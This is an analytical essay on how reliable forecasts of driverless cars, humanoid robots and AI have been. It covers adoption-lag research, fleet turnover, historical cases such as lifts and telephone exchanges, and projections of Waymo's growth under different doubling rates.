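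| Waymo, 2026 | More than a million rides a week | End of 2026 | Just over half a million in November |
| Waymo, 2026 | Service starts in more than 20 cities this year | End of 2026 | In 11 US cities by July |
| John Carmack, programmer | Level 5 cars are on sale or for hire in major US cities | 1 January 2030 | No such car |
| Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, 2025 | Robots can run a household by themselves (his median) | 2030 | Early trials of single chores |
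| A humanoid company's chief executive | Humanoids in 10% of US homes | 2030 | A few thousand humanoids doing real work worldwide in 2025 |
| Musk, 2025 | Tesla makes a million Optimus robots a year | About 2030 | Production lines under construction in April |
| Christiano, 2023 | 30% chance of AI as useful as cheap copies of human experts | July 2033 | Open |

Waymo has usually kept its promises about new cities, but it seems likely to miss its target for rides. EVMagz quotes its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying the company was "on track" for more than a million a week. Waymo would have to roughly double its weekly rides in the last six weeks of the year to meet that target. A company may have more control over when it opens in a city than over how many people ride.

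Brooks singles out the forecast that humanoids will be in 10% of US homes by 2030 as implausible. Even if factories ship as many humanoids in the second half of 2026 as they did in the first, shipments would then have to quadruple every year for four years to meet the forecast, with every robot going to an American home. By comparison, launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which Brooks gives as an example of very fast expansion for a complex technology, grew 38% a year.

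Levine's forecast is more modest than it looks, because his date is a median, so he sees about an even chance that it will take longer. If no robot can run a household in 2030, that alone won't show he was overconfident.

Carmack has bet Jeff Atwood, who co-founded the programmers' website Stack Overflow, $10,000 for charity that Level 5 self-driving cars will carry passengers in major cities by 2030. *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* defines major cities as any of the ten largest in the United States and requires the cars to drive without any attention from the passenger. Because the bet requires Level 5, Carmack would lose even if robotaxis were carrying millions of people a day in all ten cities by 2030 but could not leave the city or drive in heavy snow. A loss for Carmack would therefore not by itself show that driverless taxis had failed.

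### What would a fair test need?

A fair test would collect every forecast by a group chosen in advance, such as the heads of all companies that were testing driverless cars in 2016. It would also include the sceptics who published dates in the same period. Each forecaster would give probabilities for several years, so that "no earlier than 2032" might become a 5% chance by 2031 and a 30% chance by 2040. Someone with no stake in the result would judge the outcomes, using definitions written beforehand.

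The Brier score is one way to grade the probabilities. For each forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Christiano's 60% for ten cities by July 2023 scores 0.36, while a sceptic who said 10% would score 0.01. Someone who gave Brooks's San Francisco taxi a 5% chance of arriving before 2032 would score about 0.90, if nobody on board is the definition.

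The sceptic did better on the ten-city forecast, but one result isn't enough to tell whose probability was more sensible. If the true chance was 35%, the middle of Christiano's later range, then 60% and 10% were equally far from it. Over many similar events, either forecast would have an average squared error 0.0625 higher than a forecast of 35%. This is consistent with Christiano's remark that both were about equally unreasonable.

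Researchers would need a fair number of independent events to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. If a forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a 60% chance, and those probabilities are right, there is only about a 2% chance that seven or fewer will happen. Twenty forecasts about robotaxis in 2020 wouldn't be independent, because one technical problem could make them all wrong. The test should include forecasts about cars, aircraft, household robots and software, and compare each forecaster with someone who always predicts no change.

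The definitions also have to rely on information that somebody will publish. A good question for robotaxis might be whether, on 1 January 2030, any adult can hail a car with nobody in it in at least 25 of the 50 largest US cities. A useful second question would be whether people help the cars on fewer than one trip in 1,000, but nobody could score it unless the companies start to disclose how often this happens.

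## How long does it take to get from a working system to mass use, and could AI be faster?

Many of the missed deadlines left almost no time for a reliable system to spread. Engineers first need time to make a system reliable enough to run unsupervised. Companies then need time to build it in quantity, get permission to use it and find customers. The two periods overlap, because each further tenfold cut in the failure rate requires the operating experience of a growing fleet. Waymo has carried the public without drivers since 2020, and six years later it was still fixing how its cars handle school buses and freeway roadworks.

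Published estimates of how long technologies take to spread range from two years to more than a century, largely because researchers define "invention" and "use" differently.

### What adoption studies measure

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, the economists Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the past two centuries. The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The average was 45 years in the later journal version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010).

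They date an invention from one early event. For cars it is 1885, when Gottlieb Daimler built a vehicle with an internal combustion engine, and for steamships it is 1788, the year of the first US patent on a steamboat design. They infer when a country adopted a technology from how its use grew there. In their model, use grows quickly just after the technology arrives and then settles towards a steady trend, so a country whose growth curve is still bending sharply must have started recently. Using this method, they estimate that the US adopted steamships in 1813, 25 years after the patent.

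"Adoption" here means roughly when a country started using the technology, which may be long before it reaches a 10% share by any measure. The method is also fragile. For almost a third of the combinations of country and technology, it gave an adoption date more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those results.

Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, have since extended the data to 31 technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, find an average lag of 41 years, with large differences between technologies:

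| Technology | Event that counts as the invention | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Bell Labs makes a silicon solar cell, 1954 | 56 years |
| Cars | Daimler's vehicle, 1885 | 39 years |
| Electric cars | General Motors builds a prototype, 1973 | 37 years |
| Wind power | A large, reliable turbine opens in Denmark, 1978 | 23 years |
| 2G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Finland, 1991 | 8 years |
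| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 years |

Mobile networks appear to spread so fast partly because their timeline starts at commercial launch, after years of development, while the one for electric cars starts at a prototype. The 4G figures also count everyone within reach of a signal, including people who don't own a phone.

The choice of starting date also matters for driverless cars. A 41-year lag would end in 2028 if counted from Ernst Dickmanns's van of 1987, but in 2061 if counted from Waymo's public launch in 2020. The lag ends when an average country begins to use the technology, so neither year is a forecast of mass deployment.

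The trend in these lags is more informative than the average. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag was on average 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later, and that the pattern was much the same before and after 1950. A new technology therefore need not take 40 years just because older ones did. Fink and colleagues find that lags have shrunk about six times as fast for inventions since 1990, but the only such inventions in their data are three generations of mobile network.

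### How quickly the car fleet changes

The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) addresses mass use more directly. It measures the share of all registered US vehicles that have a given safety feature, starting from when the first model with that feature goes on sale.

| Feature | First model year | Share of vehicles in 2023 | Predicted year for 95% |
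|---|---|---|---|
| Rear camera | 2002 | 57% | 2040 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 28% | 2045 |
| Emergency braking that detects pedestrians | 2011 | 21% | 2046 |
| Cruise control with lane centring | 2014 | 5% | After 2050 |

Even when the law requires a technology, it spreads slowly. US regulators have required rear cameras on new cars since May 2018, but the institute expects it to take 22 years from then for 95% of vehicles to have one. Americans keep their cars for a long time, and the average passenger vehicle is now 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council, a US non-profit.

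Reaching 10% of the fleet takes much less time than reaching 95%. Emergency braking was available on about 4% of vehicles nine years after its introduction, and on 28% eight years after that. Lane centring reached 5% in nine years, and in a later update reported by the National Safety Council, the institute projects 24% by 2029. In both cases, reaching 10% took, or will take, a little over a decade. The 40-year figure is for reaching 95%, so it is the wrong figure to cite against a forecast of 10%.

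Robotaxis could spread through traffic faster than a feature of private cars could, because each robotaxi drives many more miles than a private car. In early 2026, Waymo's 3,000 or so cars covered about four million miles a week, or nearly 70,000 miles a year each. At that rate, 4.6 million robotaxis could drive a tenth of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year. That is fewer than half the cars sold in the US each year. It may be harder to persuade people who have already paid for a car to leave it at home.

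### Lifts and telephone exchanges

Driverless lifts are the usual example of a machine that worked long before the public would accept it. A New Hampshire Public Radio broadcast (2015) dates them to 1900 and describes passengers who stepped in, saw no operator and walked straight out. In 1945 New York's lift operators went on a strike that cost $100 million in lost taxes. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, notes that everyone who talks about automated vehicles eventually brings up this story, in which nervous riders kept operators in work until the strike forced the switch to driverless lifts.

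Nerves seem to have been only part of the reason. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* records that lifts without operators were serving private houses and small apartment buildings in the 1890s and 1900s. Tall, busy buildings were harder to serve, because fast lifts had to stop level with the floor and share out many calls efficiently. Engineers solved accurate stopping at high speed only in the early 1920s. According to Elevator World, some buildings then installed "dual control", with an operator at rush hour and push buttons for the rest of the day. So some of the 45 years between 1900 and the strike went into making lifts good enough for busier buildings.

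Telephone exchanges are a better example of delay inside an organisation. Automating call switching took nearly a century. Inventors had the technology in the 1880s, but the American telephone company AT&T began to install it only in the late 1910s. Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross (2022) find that operators were tied to nearly every other part of the business, so AT&T had to adapt the company and the machines to each other before it could start installing them.

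### Do organisations set the pace?

Rodney Brooks thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse processes that run at different speeds. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separates them as follows:

- **Research:** ten to twenty years from an idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- **Hype:** a sudden burst of attention. Advertisements for AI agents went from none to nearly universal among the AI adverts on San Francisco's buses within about a year.
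- **Deployment:** typically 20 years or more from a well-engineered product to mass adoption for software, and longer for hardware.
- **Economic change:** more than 50 years of deployment at scale.

The distinction is useful, but the numbers are rules of thumb from examples that Brooks chose. One is the operating system Linux, which began in 1991 and which Microsoft adopted in 2012. Microsoft was a rival, so its adoption is a very late date to count as "use". Brooks's *Deployment at scale takes decades* gives the example of a method that lets a robot correct its map when it recognises a place it has already visited. Two groups published the idea in 1985, and it took about 30 years to become practical. But much of that time went into research by hundreds of people and into waiting for cheap processors, so faster research might have shortened the delay.

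A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles are getting shorter. He replied that this was the familiar mistake of thinking "this time is different". Comin and Hobijn's data suggest that the cycles are getting shorter, since adoption lags have been shrinking for 200 years.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a conclusion similar to Brooks's through a different argument. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but no faster than people and institutions could adapt. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan expects AI's large effects to take "decades, not months or years", because so many things have to go right before a more capable model leads to a useful change in how an organisation works.

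Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect models to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but they still think human and organisational change will do more than capability to set the pace. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't treat these bottlenecks as permanent, and they want researchers to ask whether simulation could replace part of a trial and whether regulators could work differently. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

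AT&T's history is good evidence for this view. The view's weakness is that "decades" allows a wide range of outcomes, including a few occupations changing almost completely within five years. It would be easier to test if its supporters predicted how long most employers would keep using people for particular jobs after an AI system could do the work reliably.

### Why AI might spread faster

Chatbots are the best counterexample to a 20-year rule for software. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said more than 800 million people used it each week, about a tenth of the world's population. People could use it on the phones and browsers they already had, so OpenAI didn't need to sell them hardware. But chatbots mostly work under human supervision, so their success is weak evidence of how fast unsupervised systems could spread.

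Software updates can also spread very quickly through a fleet with a single owner. Waymo's school-bus update reached every affected car in less than two weeks, compared with the 22 years that rear cameras will need after becoming compulsory. Updates have this advantage only in existing cars with the right sensors, and faulty updates spread just as quickly.

Some organisations are also increasing their use of AI quickly. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. But these researchers build the technology and can fix it when it fails, so their use is a poor guide to how fast a hospital or a tax office would adopt it.

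More radically, AI might speed up the research that makes AI reliable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one company.

METR investigated such an acceleration at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's own contribution and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge the part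 that matters most for a forecast.

The writer Ramez Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts like these rely on tests with clear right answers. He points to internal data from OpenAI and Google in which agents handle much shorter tasks than the tests suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. Both findings can be true, because a company's models can improve twice as fast as before and still be unreliable at messy work. Naam's measure is more relevant to unsupervised use.

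### What faster research would leave in place

Suppose a product needs four years of research and repair and six years of everything else, one after the other. If AI doubles the speed of research, the total falls from ten years to eight. If AI makes research ten times faster, the total is still 6.4 years. Further gains have to come from the other six years, and research can help with these only indirectly:

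| Bottleneck | How faster research might help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Better simulators, and models that learn more from each failure | Rare events still have to happen before anyone can count them |
| Manufacturing | Cheaper sensors and simpler designs | Factories and supply chains |
| Regulation | Better evidence, sooner | Consultations, political disputes and appeals |
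| Liability | More precise reconstruction of accidents | Courts and insurers decide who pays |
| Trust | Fewer visible failures | People wait to see how others get on |

Waymo's freeway failure shows that some faults appear only after enough driving, which limits how much AI could speed up deployment. In 2026 the company took about five weeks to write and release its update for closed lanes, which AI might cut to a few days. But cars began entering closed lanes again 14 weeks after they returned to freeways, and better programming would not have made those closures happen sooner. A simulator might have revealed the problem if its designers had thought to include similar closures.

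Regulation can be slow even when hardly anyone objects. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a US rule to drop a self-reporting requirement for commercial drivers. The regulator proposed the change in May 2025 and received seven relevant comments. Six supported it and the seventh asked for a clarification, but the change still took about a year. Deciding liability can take far longer. The Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus almost 17 years after flight 447 crashed.

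Software agents avoid several of these delays because they need no factory and gain experience quickly. If an agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day, three days without an error would show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000, provided the requests stay similar and someone checks them all. Kalra and Paddock's equivalent test for driverless cars requires 275 million miles without a fatal crash. Faster research should therefore bring mass deployment forward more for agents in easily checked office work than for driverless cars or household robots.

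### A projection for driverless cars

Suppose driverless cars in the United States now cover six million miles a week. This is an assumption, and probably a generous one. Waymo publishes a cumulative total, 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, and its last public weekly figure was four million in March. Six million miles a week is about 312 million a year, or 0.01% of the national total of 3.2 trillion. To reach 10%, the mileage must grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings:

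years to reach 10% = log₂(10% / 0.01%) × years per doubling ≈ 10 × years per doubling

If the cars actually start from four million miles a week, they need about 10.6 doublings, which adds seven months to the projection at one doubling a year.

The doubling time matters far more, and Waymo's paid rides are a rough guide to it. *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025) reports that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Weekly rides passed 400,000 in February 2026 and were just over 500,000 in November.

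| Source of the growth rate | Time per doubling | Ten doublings | Reaches 10% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's rides, May 2023 to April 2025 | 5 months | 4 years | 2031 |
| Assumed yearly doubling | 12 months | 10 years | 2036 |
| Waymo's rides, April 2025 to November 2026 | 19 months | 16 years | 2042 |
| Waymo's rides, February to November 2026 | 28 months | 23 years | 2050 |

Extrapolating from Waymo's record gives dates almost 20 years apart, depending on which months a forecaster uses. Harvey used the fastest period and thought Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026, but it had fewer than half that many by then.

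Ride counts are also an imperfect proxy for miles. Waymo's weekly mileage doubled between October 2025 and March 2026, much faster than its rides grew, perhaps because its cars had begun to use freeways and make longer trips. The cars drive some of those miles empty between passengers, so if they drove a tenth of all miles, they would provide less than a tenth of people's travel.

Each row of the table assumes constant growth, but each doubling requires twice as many new cars as the one before. Waymo's next doubling would take roughly 4,500 more cars, while the tenth would take about 2.3 million more, along with depots, chargers, cleaners and permits in places where taxis are less profitable than in San Francisco. Growth could speed up if cars become much cheaper, if carmakers sell driverless cars to private owners, or if several companies expand at once. But a serious crash could end a company's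 driverless service for good, as happened to Cruise.

New technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, on which growth slows as the market fills up, but this slowing matters less than one might expect. If driverless cars could eventually take 20% of all miles and their mileage doubled yearly at first, they would reach 10% in about 11 years, compared with ten if the doubling never slowed. If they could take only 12%, because they suit only dense cities, they would need about 12.5 years. With a ceiling below 10%, they would never reach that share.

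One more year of data would help separate these paths. The current six million miles a week would grow to 12 million by December 2027 if mileage doubles every year, about nine million if it doubles every 19 months, and about eight million if it doubles every 28 months.
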